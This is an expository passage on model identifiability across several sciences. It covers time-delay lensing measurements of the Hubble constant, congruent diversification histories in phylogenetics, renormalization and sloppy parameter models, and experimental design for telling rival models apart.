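The 2020 analysis also used information from 33 other lens galaxies that had no measured delays. This gave 67.4, close to the early-universe value, with an error of about 5 per cent. Better spectra later revealed systematic errors of about 3 per cent in the speeds for those galaxies, and Birrer, Buckley-Geer and colleagues (2025), in *TDCOSMO 2025*, advised discarding the combined result.

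The latest analysis, *TDCOSMO 2026* (Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues, 2026), covers eleven lenses. Nine of them have maps of stellar speeds, many from the James Webb Space Telescope.

| Year | Lenses with delays | Mass profile | $H_0$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | Fixed form | 73.3 | 2.4% |
| 2020 | 7 | Fixed form | 74.2 | 2.2% |
| 2020 | 7 | $\lambda$ free | 74.5 | 7.9% |
| 2025 | 8 | $\lambda$ free | 71.6 | 5.0% |
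| 2026 | 11 | $\lambda$ free | 71.1 | 3.3% |

The part of $\lambda$ that belongs to the galaxies themselves averages 0.94 ± 0.05 in the 2026 data, so the older assumption of 1 is still tenable. But that assumption affects $H_0$. In a version of the analysis that used no outside information on the density of matter, $H_0$ was 70.6, and setting $\lambda$ to 1 would have raised it to about 75.5.

Even with $\lambda$ free, the result depends on some assumptions. When Birrer and colleagues changed their assumption about how the stars' motions line up within each galaxy, $H_0$ rose by 0.7 of its standard error, the largest shift among their tests. Matter along the line of sight acts like a further sheet, and they have to estimate its effect by comparing counts of nearby galaxies with a simulation. Adding 23 lens galaxies without delays gave an $H_0$ of 71.3 and an average $\lambda$ of 0.99, but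 this assumes that these galaxies have the same kind of mass profile as the other eleven. Including them somewhat increased the spread of $\lambda$ between galaxies, which hints that the profiles differ slightly.

A value of 71.1 ± 2.4 lies between the two disputed figures and cannot exclude either. Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026), in a companion letter also titled *TDCOSMO 2026*, expect approved observations with the Webb telescope to reduce the error to 1.5 per cent.

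### Many histories behind one tree

Biologists can compare the DNA of living species to draw a family tree with a date at each branching. Thousands of studies have used these dates to estimate how often species split (the speciation rate) and died out (the extinction rate).

If speciation and extinction rates are constant, a tree of surviving species can be used to learn about extinction. An old branch appears in the tree only if it still has living descendants, whereas many recent branches appear because they have not had time to die out. Extinction therefore makes the tree seem to branch faster towards the present, but so would a real increase in speciation.

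Louca and Pennell (2020), in *Extant timetrees are consistent with a myriad of diversification histories*, worked out the full extent of this ambiguity. They let both rates change over time in any smooth way, provided that all species share the same rates at any moment. Let $b(\tau)$ be the speciation rate at a time $\tau$ before the present (biologists usually write $\lambda$), let $\mu(\tau)$ be the extinction rate, and let $P(\tau)$ be the probability that a species alive at that time has a descendant in the tree. The "pulled" speciation rate is

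$$b_p(\tau)=b(\tau)\,P(\tau).$$

$b_p$ is the rate at which the tree itself is expected to branch. The probability of any tree depends on the two rates only through $b_p$, so two histories with the same $b_p$ are observationally equivalent. Louca and Pennell call them congruent.

To generate the class, they define a second identifiable quantity, the pulled diversification rate:

$$r_p=b-\mu+\frac{1}{b}\frac{db}{d\tau}.$$

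If the tree contains every living species, congruent histories have the same $r_p$ and the same speciation rate today. We can therefore choose any extinction history $\mu^*$ we like, start from today's speciation rate and solve

$$\frac{db^*}{d\tau}=b^*\left(r_p+\mu^*-b^*\right)$$

backwards in time. The solution is the speciation history that goes with the chosen extinction history.

Suppose a group has always had a speciation rate of 0.2 per species per million years and no extinction, so $r_p=0.2$. For a constant extinction rate $\mu^*$, the matching speciation rate is

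$$b^*(\tau)=\frac{0.2+\mu^*}{1+5\mu^*e^{-(0.2+\mu^*)\tau}}.$$

| Extinction rate | Speciation 10 million years ago | Speciation now | Net growth 10 million years ago | Net growth now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

In the first history the group is growing as fast as ever, in the second its growth has halved, and in the third it has been shrinking for about 1.6 million years. Any given tree of living species has the same probability under all three histories. In the third, species were splitting at a rate of 0.5 when the group was ten million years from the present, but only 40 per cent of the species alive then have living descendants, so the tree still branches at a rate of 0.2 at that point.

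Louca and Pennell fitted a model with exponentially changing rates to a tree of 79,874 seed plants. They then chose a different extinction rate over time and solved for the speciation rate that would fit the tree equally well. The rates in this new history had the opposite trends to those in the fitted model. They also used simulations to build four congruent, or indistinguishable, histories. One had a mass extinction, another had a temporary drop in speciation at about the same time, and a third had a mass extinction at a different time.

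Biologists had known of special cases. *Swapping Birth and Death* (2019), for example, showed that if the rates are constant but the share of living species included in the tree is unknown, the tree can determine only two combinations of the three unknowns. A speciation rate of 0.2 and an extinction rate of 0.1 with a complete tree are then equivalent to rates of 0.4 and 0.3 with half the species missing.

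Most studies had avoided the problem by assuming a form for the rates, such as an exponential curve, which usually leaves one best fit. But Louca and Pennell point out that fitting finds the history of that form closest to the congruence class, and this history may be far from the one closest to the truth. Two teams could each choose a form flexible enough to approximate the true history and still report opposite trends, even with unlimited data.

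### Restricting the rates to steps

Legried and Terhorst (2022) proved in *A class of identifiable phylogenetic birth–death models* that the ambiguity disappears if the rates are constant except for a limited number of sudden jumps. If each rate has at most $K$ levels and the share of living species in the tree is known, both rates are identifiable from a tree with more than $8K$ branchings. For five levels, 41 branchings are enough.

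This does not contradict Louca and Pennell. In the table above, the speciation rate is constant in the first history and changes smoothly in the other two. A biologist who allows the rate to change only in steps has excluded those two before looking at any data.

A history restricted to steps can still approximate any smooth history as closely as one likes. Legried and Terhorst replaced each of Louca and Pennell's four simulated histories with a 50-step version, and by their theorem these versions are distinguishable in principle. But Legried and Terhorst also noted that no realistic amount of data would separate a smooth history from its 50-step version. Since the smooth histories are exactly equivalent to one another, realistic data could hardly separate the step versions either.

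### Comparing a few hypotheses

In *Studying speciation and extinction dynamics from phylogenies*, Morlon, Robin and Hartig (2022) objected that biologists usually want to compare a few hypotheses they had reasons to propose, and rarely want to reconstruct an arbitrary curve. Morlon and colleagues also argued that most congruent histories correspond to no hypothesis, and that the pulled rates are hard to interpret biologically.

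Their example is the vangas, a family of birds in Madagascar. They compared four models, in which speciation was either constant or slowing exponentially, with or without extinction. The best model had no extinction and a speciation rate of $0.018\,e^{0.1\tau}$ per million years, so speciation was fast at first and then slowed. Within the congruence class, speciation still slowed for every constant extinction rate they tried. A constant speciation rate would have required negative extinction, which is impossible.

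The slowdown holds throughout the class. Since $P$ can't exceed 1, the true speciation rate can't be lower than the pulled rate, which here equals the fitted curve. The true rate was therefore at least 0.13 twenty million years ago. Today's rate is 0.018 in every congruent history because the tree is complete. If the fitted curve is accurate, speciation fell at least sevenfold, whatever the extinction rates were.

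The finding that extinctions were negligible is much weaker. Every congruence class contains exactly one history with no extinction and a complete tree, so a model without extinction can always match the data if its speciation curve has the right shape. The vanga tree favoured no extinction only because the speciation rate had to be exponential in all the models where it varied.

Comparing hypotheses also fails if two serious candidates are congruent. A mass extinction and a temporary drop in speciation are both reasonable hypotheses, and Louca and Pennell's simulations show that they can be exactly equivalent. Morlon and colleagues suggest choosing between such hypotheses using priors or a preference for simplicity. They cite a method that separates mass extinctions from rate changes by assuming that about 10 per cent of species survive a mass extinction. That may be reasonable, but any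 preference between equivalent histories then comes from the assumption and not from the tree. Morlon and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether the best-supported hypothesis, or the simplest member of a class, is usually close to the truth.

### Adding fossils

Fossils can record species that left no living descendants, which the tree lacks. In the third history in the table, about two and a half times as many species were alive ten million years ago as the tree shows, and a good fossil record could reveal the missing ones. If the extinction rate and the share of living species included in the tree are known from other sources, only one speciation history fits the tree.

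Models that combine trees with fossils require assumptions about how fossils form and how people find them. Morlon and colleagues report that if the rates of speciation, extinction and fossil finds are all constant, the combined data identify all three, even when the fraction of living species included in the tree is unknown. In 2022 they still listed it as an open question whether this holds when the rates vary freely over time. Many groups also have a sparse fossil record.

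By 2025 researchers largely agreed on the mathematics but not on its practical importance. Rannala and Yang (2025), in *Reading tree leaves*, agree that freely varying rates are not identifiable and that rates that change in a limited number of steps are. They add that real data sets may still not contain enough information to recover arbitrary rate histories reliably.

### What the assumed form contributed

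In both fields, part of the earlier precision came from the assumed form of the model. Assuming a power law for the mass of a galaxy sets $\lambda$ to 1, and assuming an exponential curve for speciation typically leaves at most one history in each congruence class. Neither assumption makes the fit noticeably worse, so checking the fit would not reveal that the precision depends on it.

The astronomers' assumption had more support than the biologists'. Astronomers chose the power law partly because it described the motions of stars and the X-ray emission of nearby galaxies well, and the newest lens data are consistent with it. Louca and Pennell say that biologists have rarely had a biological reason for assuming exponential rates.

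The astronomers also had less to find out. Each lens galaxy leaves a single number ambiguous, and they can measure it from stellar speeds. This let them reduce the error from 8 to 3.3 per cent in six years without returning to the old assumption. The biologists lack a whole curve, the extinction rate at every moment in the past. If fossils fixed the extinction rate for the last ten million years, a complete tree would also fix the speciation rate for that period, but both rates would remain undetermined for earlier times.

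## Why do most microscopic details not affect large-scale behaviour?

Engineers can predict how honey flows through a pipe from its density and viscosity, without knowing the shape of its molecules. Another liquid with the same density and viscosity would flow the same way, even if its molecules were different. A fine enough measurement would distinguish the two liquids, so models of them are not observationally equivalent, but their differences become harder to detect as the observations become coarser.

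Physicists use a procedure called the renormalization group to work out which differences fade and how quickly. *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) describes its steps as coarse-graining, averaging out the fine details, and rescaling the parameters so that the new description can be compared with the old one. Physicists repeat these steps and track how the parameters change.

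### Adding pairs of numbers

The simplest case is a long list of independent random numbers, all from the same distribution. We replace each pair $x_1, x_2$ by $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, which gives a list half as long, and then do the same to the new list. The cumulants of independent numbers add up, as they did for the stages of the repair job, and dividing a number by $\sqrt2$ divides its $m$-th cumulant by $2^{m/2}$. Each round therefore changes the $m$-th cumulant to

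$$\kappa_m'=\frac{2\kappa_m}{2^{m/2}}=2^{\,1-m/2}\,\kappa_m.$$

| Cumulant | Factor in one round | Factor in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.41 | 32 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Third (lopsidedness) | 0.71 | 1/32 |
| Fourth (weight of the tails) | 0.50 | 1/1,024 |

Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows from round to round, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays the same, as the variance does.

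Suppose one list comes from tosses of a fair coin, scored 1 and −1, and another from exponential waiting times with a variance of 1, shifted so that their mean is 0. The third cumulants start at 0 for the coin and 2 for the waiting times, and after ten rounds they are 0 and 0.06. The fourth cumulants start at −2 and 6 and shrink to −0.002 and 0.006. By the central limit theorem, the distributions of both lists approach a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Further rounds leave this curve unchanged, so it is a fixed point of the procedure.

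The mean, by contrast, grows. If it starts at 0.01 instead of zero, it reaches 0.32 after ten rounds and about 10 after twenty. The list therefore stays near the fixed point only if its mean is almost exactly zero, while the higher cumulants can start almost anywhere.

The procedure also loses information, since nobody can recover two numbers from their sum alone. *Journey from the Wilson exact RG towards the Wegner-Morris Fokker-Planck RG* (2025) argues that many microscopic theories could not lead to the same large-scale theory without some such loss.

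### Removing spins from a magnet

In the Ising model of a magnet, each atom has a spin that points up (1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins tend to point the same way. If the atoms form a chain, the probability of an arrangement of spins is proportional to $e^{K(s_1s_2+s_2s_3+\dots)}$, where $s_i$ is the $i$-th spin and the coupling $K$ is smaller at higher temperatures.

To coarsen the chain, we ignore every second spin. Summing over both values of $s_2$ gives a weight of $2\cosh 2K$ if its neighbours $s_1$ and $s_3$ agree and a weight of 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling $K'$ between $s_1$ and $s_3$ would give the same ratio of weights if

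$$e^{2K'}=\cosh 2K.$$

Starting from $K=1$, three rounds reduce the coupling to 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. Distant spins in the chain are therefore almost independent at any temperature above absolute zero.

On a two-dimensional grid, removing spins creates couplings between more distant spins, so the calculation needs many more parameters. The grid has a critical temperature, below which most spins agree even over long distances. At this temperature, patches of agreeing spins occur in every size, and the grid looks statistically the same at every scale. Near the fixed point that describes this state, the only two relevant parameters are the temperature's distance from its critical value and the strength of any external magnetic field.

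Let $t$ be the distance from the critical temperature, as a fraction of that temperature, and suppose that each round shrinks all lengths by a factor $b$ and multiplies $t$ by $b^{y}$. The correlation length $\xi$, roughly the size of the largest patches, then satisfies

$$\xi(t)=b^n\,\xi\!\left(b^{ny}t\right)$$

after $n$ rounds. If we stop when $b^{ny}t$ reaches 1, then $b^n=t^{-1/y}$, so $\xi$ is proportional to $t^{-1/y}$. The exponent depends only on $y$, which is a property of the fixed point and not of the material we started with.

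### Fluids and magnets with the same exponent

Materials that approach the same fixed point at their critical temperatures have the same critical exponents. This is called universality, and the materials that share a fixed point form a universality class.

As a fluid warms towards its critical temperature, for example, the difference in density between the liquid and its vapour shrinks to zero in proportion to $t^{\beta}$. The magnetization of a magnet whose spins line up along a single axis vanishes in the same way. Measured values of $\beta$ for such fluids and magnets are typically between about 0.32 and 0.34, and calculations for the three-dimensional Ising model give 0.326. An older theory that ignores fluctuations predicts 0.5. Moving ten times closer to the critical temperature would shrink the density difference by a factor of 3.2 under that theory, but only by a factor of 2.1 with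 the Ising value.

The exponent follows from the growth rates of the two relevant parameters. If $d$ is the number of dimensions, $y_t$ the exponent for temperature and $y_h$ the one for the magnetic field, then

$$\beta=\frac{d-y_h}{y_t}.$$

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) gives the exact values for two dimensions, $y_t=1$ and $y_h=15/8$, which make $\beta$ equal to 1/8.

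The microscopic details still determine where the critical point is. Xenon reaches it at about 290 kelvin and water at about 647, although both have the same exponents. The exponents do depend on symmetry. A three-dimensional magnet whose spins can point in any direction belongs to a different class, with a $\beta$ of about 0.37. A measured exponent near 0.33 is therefore good evidence about a material's universality class, but almost no evidence about the forces between its atoms.

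### Stiff and sloppy directions

The renormalization group requires a rule for how the parameters change in each round, and for most models outside physics nobody has one. We can instead ask how precisely the available data would determine each combination of parameters. The Fisher information matrix answers this for small changes. For data $x$ and parameters $\theta_\mu$, its entries are

$$g_{\mu\nu}=\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\,\frac{\partial\log P(x\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta_\mu}\,\frac{\partial\log P(x\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta_\nu}.$$

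If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the matrix equals $J^{\mathsf T}J/\sigma^2$, where $J$ lists how fast each predicted measurement changes with each parameter.

Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how much information the data contain about that combination. With enough data, the combination's standard error is about $1/\sqrt\lambda$. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small ones are called sloppy. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, small changes along its eigenvector don't change the predictions to first order. For example, lowering the parcel's weight and raising the scale's zero error by the same amount leaves the predicted reading the same.

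Suppose a signal is the sum of two decaying terms, $e^{-\theta_1t}+e^{-\theta_2t}$, with rates of 1 and 1.2, and someone measures it at times 1 and 2 with an error of 0.001. The eigenvalues are about 330,000 and 660. The data fix the stiff combination, $0.79\,\theta_1+0.61\,\theta_2$, to within about 0.002, but the sloppy combination, $0.61\,\theta_1-0.79\,\theta_2$, only to within about 0.04. The sloppy combination is harder to determine because a faster decay in one term can largely make up for a slower decay in the other. Determining it to within 0.002 would require repeating the measurements about 500 times.

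The eigenvalues also depend on the units. Switching a rate from hertz to kilohertz multiplies the corresponding row and column of the matrix by 1,000 but changes no prediction (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015, *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*). Modellers therefore usually work with the logarithms of the parameters, so that the matrix measures the effect of relative changes.

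### A hierarchy that appears only at a distance

Machta and colleagues used the Fisher information matrix to show how microscopic parameters become sloppy. In their first model, particles start at one site on a line. At each step, a particle can stay put or hop up to three sites in either direction, and each of these seven possibilities has its own parameter. The parameters need not add up to 1, so particles can also appear or disappear. The data are the particle densities at all the sites.

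After one step, the density at each site equals one of the parameters, so all seven eigenvalues are equal. After many steps, the cloud of particles approaches a bell curve. The stiffest combination of parameters then controls the total number of particles, the next controls their average drift, and the third controls how fast they spread. The remaining combinations affect only finer features of the cloud's shape, such as its skewness.

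For a cloud with no average drift, Machta and colleagues found that the eigenvalues change with time $t$ roughly as

$$t^{3/2},\quad t^{1/2},\quad t^{-1/2},\quad t^{-3/2},\ \dots$$

If the observer waits 100 times as long, the information about the total number grows 1,000-fold and the information about drift grows tenfold, while the information about the rate of spreading falls to a tenth and the information about skewness to a thousandth. This is why the diffusion equation, which contains only the first three quantities, works for so many substances, and why nobody can infer the bond angle of a water molecule from a measurement of diffusion.

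Raju, Machta and Sethna (2017), in *Information loss under coarse-graining*, considered a different kind of coarsening, in which they followed a particle's whole path but recorded only every $n$-th position. For steps whose distribution is close to a bell curve, this multiplies the information about the $m$-th cumulant of a single step by $n^{1-m}$. The information about the mean stays the same, because estimating the mean requires only the two ends of the path. Recording every hundredth position leaves a hundredth of the information about the variance and a ten-thousandth of the information about skewness.

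Machta and colleagues' second model was an Ising magnet on a 64 by 64 grid of spins at its critical temperature. Its 13 parameters were a magnetic field and 12 couplings between nearby spins. When every spin was visible, the data contained a lot of information about the field and about the combination of couplings that sets the distance from the critical temperature. The other 11 combinations had smaller eigenvalues, similar to one another in size, so the data could still determine them all.

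The researchers then hid half of the spins in a checkerboard pattern, then half of those that remained, and so on. The two largest eigenvalues hardly changed, while the others fell at different rates. In theory, each round of hiding multiplies the information about a combination with exponent $y$ by $2^{\,y-1}$. This factor is 1/2 for $y=0$ and 1/8 for $y=-2$. After four rounds, a sixteenth of the spins remain, and the data contain about 1/4,000 of the original information about a combination with $y=-2$.

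Machta and colleagues matched the three groups of shrinking eigenvalues to exponents of 0, −2 and −4. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) labels them 0, −1 and −2 in a later version of the same figure. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the general pattern than for the exact rates.

Raju and colleagues derived this pattern for a wide range of statistical systems near a critical point. They assumed that each round multiplies the parameters by fixed factors, as in the example with pairs, and that the system's free energy splits into a smooth part and a part that becomes singular at the critical point. Under these assumptions, information about relevant parameters survives coarsening and information about irrelevant ones shrinks. They said that their confidence in the argument came from the earlier simulations. *Naturalness and Fisher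 Information* (2026) obtains a sharper contrast near the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, a standard starting point for calculating critical exponents. As the scale increases, its measure of information grows without limit for the relevant parameter and falls to zero for the irrelevant one.

A detail that is irrelevant at large scales can still be visible at small ones. Tomiya (2026), in *Information geometry of continuum limits in lattice field theory*, showed this in a solvable model of interacting particles on a grid. Physicists use such grids to approximate continuous space, and they want results that do not depend on the choice of grid. As the grid became finer, observations of long-distance behaviour came to contain almost no information about the grid's setup compared with their information about the particles' mass. But if the observations included correlations at the scale of the grid,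 both kinds of information shrank at the same rate, so the details never became negligible by comparison. The only exception among the eight kinds of change Tomiya tested numerically was one that imitates a change in interaction strength.

### Sloppy models of living cells

Many models in biology have a similar hierarchy, although nobody has coarse-grained them step by step. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division, metabolism and daily rhythms, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters each. They calculated how much slight changes in the parameters would alter the predicted concentrations of all the molecules over time.

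In every model, the eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over many powers of ten. In 16 of the 17, the largest was more than a million times the smallest. In those 16, the sloppiest parameter combination could vary more than 1,000 times as far as the stiffest before changing the predictions by the same amount.

One of the models describes how growth factors send signals inside a type of rat cell. Its developers, Brown and colleagues, had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. Every parameter remained uncertain by a factor of more than 50. Yet the model predicted fairly precisely how the cells would respond to new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions. This is possible when the predictions depend on the same stiff combinations of parameters as the data.

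More data of the same kind might not have made the parameter estimates much more precise. Gutenkunst and colleagues supposed that each model was exactly right and that researchers had 100 measurements per parameter, each accurate to 10 per cent. In most of the models, many parameters would still have been uncertain by more than 100 per cent.

Measuring each parameter separately is a difficult alternative. The measurements have to be very precise, because even a small error along a stiff direction changes the predictions, and they have to cover every parameter. In the signalling model, Gutenkunst and colleagues found that one poorly known parameter could make a prediction uncertain even if the other 47 were known precisely. They advised modellers to focus on predictions rather than parameter values.

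### Could better experiments fix every parameter?

The advice was controversial. *Reverse engineering and identification in systems biology* describes a broad discussion about whether the results reveal fundamental limits to modelling living systems, and warns that the results could be misunderstood.

In 2010 Apgar and colleagues showed that sloppiness need not prevent researchers from measuring parameters. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) describes how Apgar's group searched about 164,000 possible experiments on the same 48-parameter signalling model and found five that together should determine every parameter to within 10 per cent. The experiments would expose the cells to different doses of growth factors and change the amounts of certain proteins.

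None of the five experiments could determine all the parameters alone, but each left different combinations uncertain. Combining them works because the information matrices of independent experiments add. Suppose one experiment has information of 1,000,000 about a parameter $p$ and 1 about a parameter $q$, and a second experiment has the reverse. Each alone leaves one parameter with a standard error of about 1, but together they reduce the standard error of both to about 0.001.

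Apgar and colleagues showed that five experiments could determine the parameters of a sloppy model, but they simulated the experiments and generated the data from the model itself. White and colleagues asked what would happen if the model only approximated the cell.

To find out, White and colleagues built a more detailed model with 70 parameters and used it in place of the real cell. For many enzyme reactions, the original model uses a single formula for the overall rate, whereas the detailed model follows the enzyme as it binds to another molecule and then releases the product. Both models could fit data like those from the original experiments. But when they fitted the original model to simulated results from the five chosen experiments, it fitted badly and made worse predictions than before, even though the parameter estimates were precise.

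The simpler model left out details that became relevant in the chosen experiments. White and colleagues found the same problem with models of DNA repair. They used a model as a stand-in for reality, so they did not show that the five experiments would fail in living cells. They did show that a small standard error does not guarantee a meaningful parameter value if the model omits something that matters in the new experiments. A bad fit is still useful for finding out what the model has left out.

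Transtrum and colleagues also questioned the purpose of such experiments. Someone who needs the diffusion constant of a liquid can measure it directly, and learning every mechanical and electrical property of the molecules first would waste a great deal of effort. But a drug developer may need the rate of one particular reaction because the drug will change it. If that rate lies along a sloppy direction, a model can predict the cell's normal behaviour well even when its value for the rate is wrong.

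A model can also be sloppy even when the data determine all its parameters. Quinn and colleagues give the standard cosmological model as an example. Its eigenvalues span many powers of ten, but measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe are so precise that they determine even the sloppiest combination of parameters.

### Removing parameters at the edge of a model

If the data barely constrain a combination of parameters, we may be able to remove it without harming the fit. The manifold boundary approximation method is used to find a physically meaningful way to do this. Setting a small eigenvalue to zero is not enough, because its eigenvector usually mixes many parameters with no obvious physical interpretation.

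We can treat a model's predictions as a point in a space with one coordinate for each measurement. As the parameters vary, the point traces out a surface called the model manifold. In a sloppy model, the manifold is long in a few directions and extremely thin in the others, like a ribbon with many more dimensions. It has edges because the predictions often stay finite even when some parameters go to zero or infinity. Changing the units of a parameter doesn't change the manifold's width in any direction.

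Transtrum and colleagues describe the method in four steps. First, the modeller finds the sloppiest combination of parameters and, second, follows the straightest possible path across the manifold in that direction until it reaches an edge. Third, the modeller identifies which parameters go to extreme values there and writes down the simpler model that holds in this limit and, fourth, fits that model to the behaviour of the original. The procedure is then repeated to remove another parameter.

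In the signalling model, one such limit involves an enzyme reaction with the rate

$$\frac{k\,A\,B}{K+A},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are concentrations and $k$ and $K$ are parameters. If $k$ and $K$ both go to infinity while their ratio stays fixed, the rate becomes $(k/K)AB$. Suppose $A$ never exceeds 1 and $B$ is 1. With $k=500$ and $K=100$, the rate at $A=1$ is 4.95. With $k=5{,}000$ and $K=1{,}000$, it is 4.995. Unless the measurements can detect a difference of 1 per cent, they determine only the ratio.

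Researchers repeated the procedure to reduce the signalling model from 48 parameters and 29 equations to 12 parameters and 6 equations. The smaller model fitted the same data, made the same predictions and was no longer sloppy. One of its 12 parameters combines seven of the original ones, which shows how changes in several reactions could compensate for one another.

The reduced model summarises what the data constrain. Quinn and colleagues stress that the true value of $K$ may be far from the limit if the data do not constrain it, so the model's success doesn't mean that $K$ is infinite or even large. The method can also miss useful simplifications that lie away from the edges. For example, a coupling between distant spins in a magnet can be positive or negative, so the natural way to remove it is to set it to zero, which is not at an edge.

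### What has a proof and what is only an observation?

For sums of random numbers, we can prove that coarsening suppresses most details. Raju and colleagues extended the result to systems near a critical point, under the assumptions described above. The models in systems biology do not meet these conditions, because a network of chemical reactions doesn't turn into a similar network with rescaled parameters when we look at it more coarsely. Quinn and colleagues therefore say only that the two kinds of sloppiness may be qualitatively similar.

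There is a separate proof for models that predict a smooth curve and have normally distributed errors. Suppose the prediction at time $t$ can be written as $a_0+a_1t+a_2t^2+\dots$, where every coefficient lies between −1 and 1, and $t$ lies between $-T$ and $T$, with $T$ less than 1. If we keep only the first $N$ terms, the error is at most

$$T^N+T^{N+1}+\dots=\frac{T^N}{1-T}.$$

For $T=0.5$ and $N=10$, this is about 0.002, so even a model with 1,000 parameters can predict only curves within about 0.002 of a curve with ten coefficients. Quinn and colleagues review stronger versions of this argument, which show that the successive widths of the manifold have upper limits that shrink by a roughly constant factor from one width to the next. The proof applies to sums of decaying terms and to some models of enzymes and epidemics. It does not apply to the Ising model, which predicts the probabilities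 of whole arrangements of spins instead of a curve with errors around it.

A large gap between fast and slow processes can also make parameters sloppy. In *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy*, Kumar, Parimi and colleagues (2026) studied an 11-parameter model of an electrical generator. After a disturbance, the rotor swings back and forth for about a second, while the generator's magnetic fields adjust more slowly. In data recorded three to five seconds after the disturbance, the rotor's inertia and damping were the two sloppiest parameters, with eigenvalues nine and eleven orders of magnitude below the largest.

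By then the swing has died out, and the rotor simply follows the slowly changing fields. Kumar and colleagues proved, under stated conditions, that four of the five simplifications found by the manifold boundary method follow from this difference in speed, but the fifth does not. They also showed that recording the first two seconds instead makes the inertia the best-determined parameter. Whether the inertia is sloppy therefore depends on what is observed.

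However, different speeds cannot be the general explanation. Quinn and colleagues report that a typical sloppy model of a cell remains sloppy even if every rate constant equals one. In neural networks, the structure of the data may matter. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) analyses simplified linear networks and connects their sloppiness to input data in which each pattern of variation is weaker than the last by a constant factor.

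No proof covers all the models in which researchers have observed sloppiness. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024) still describes why sloppiness is so common as an open question, and the geometric arguments as the best explanation so far.

The analogy with physics is also limited because a typical sloppy model has no sharp boundary between parameters that matter and parameters that don't. Near a critical point, the sign of an exponent separates relevant parameters from irrelevant ones. In a typical sloppy model, the eigenvalues decline steadily with no gap, so the number of parameters worth keeping depends on how precise the data are. A physicist can often tell from the fixed point that a coupling between distant spins will be irrelevant when added to the Ising model, but a biologist who adds a reaction to a model of a cell usually has to recalculate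 the eigenvalues for each planned experiment to find out whether it matters.

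## Which new observations would separate the remaining mechanisms?

When several models fit the existing data, an investigator can work out what each predicts for observations nobody has made yet, then measure where the predictions differ most relative to the noise. If the models predict the same result for every feasible measurement, the investigator has to keep them all and work with the range of answers they allow.

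### Where to look for a difference

A second observable can separate models if it depends on the same parameters as the first. Mutation counts did this for the models of Lenski's fitness curve, and the speeds of stars did it for lens galaxies. If each model has a spare parameter that affects only the new observable, they can all match any result, so the measurement can't separate them. The models also have to predict the quantity that the instrument records. *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005) gives the example of soil moisture. A model may predict the average over several metres of ground, while a small soil sample gives the value at a single point.

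An intervention can separate models that passive observation cannot, such as the two causal directions between a pair of Gaussian variables. For the drug that left the blood at a rate of 0.3 per hour, blood readings could not separate the kidneys' share from the liver's. A doctor could give a second drug that stops the kidneys from removing the first. The rate would fall to 0.2 if the kidneys accounted for 0.1, and to 0.1 if they accounted for 0.2. But if the second drug also slowed the liver's removal of the first, the doctor would overestimate the kidneys' share.

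Observing the same process at a finer scale is sometimes enough to separate the mechanisms. Repair jobs with 100 exponential stages are hard to distinguish from jobs with 25 longer, more regular stages by their total times, but a foreman who notes when each stage ends can tell them apart after one job.

An investigator who cannot observe the stages can look for departures from the bell curve, which are largest when there are few stages. Detecting the skewness takes about 600 records for a job with 100 exponential stages but only about 24 for a job with four, although the second figure is rough because the sample is so small. Short jobs are therefore much more informative than long ones, provided their stages are of the same kind.

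### Choosing when to measure

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and decays, and the two surviving models predict $1/(1+t)$ and $e^{-t}$ at time $t$. Each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the average of $n$ readings has a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt n$. The two predictions are two standard errors apart when

$$n=\left(\frac{2\times 0.1}{\text{difference between the curves}}\right)^2.$$

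| Time | $1/(1+t)$ | $e^{-t}$ | Difference | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.819 | 0.015 | about 190 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.368 | 0.132 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.286 | 0.082 | 0.204 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.000 | 0.091 | 5 |

The difference is greatest at about $t=2.5$. Much earlier, both curves are still close to 1, and much later, both are close to 0.

Even at the best time to measure, one reading is weak evidence. An experimenter who picks the nearer curve will be wrong about 15 per cent of the time with one reading and 2 per cent with the average of four. If the four readings average 0.6, neither model is credible, and the experimenter needs to consider another mechanism.

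The best time to measure also depends on the measurement error. If the error were 10 per cent of the true value instead of a fixed 0.1, later readings would always be better, because the ratio between the curves keeps growing.

### When the rival can adjust

In practice the decay rate is usually unknown, so the second model is $e^{-bt}$ with $b$ free. A reading at $t=2.5$ then can't separate the two models on its own. If the true curve is $1/(1+t)$, an exponential with $b\approx0.50$ also passes through 0.286 at that time, so repeating the reading there doesn't help.

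The statisticians Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a solution in 1975, which is now called T-optimality. The experimenter assumes that one model is true, lets the rival fit the planned readings as well as it can, and chooses the readings that leave the rival with the largest misfit. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) describes this as making the sum of squares in a test for lack of fit large. If a share $w_i$ of the readings is taken at time $t_i$, the quantity to maximize here is

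$$T=\min_b\sum_i w_i\left[\frac{1}{1+t_i}-e^{-bt_i}\right]^2.$$

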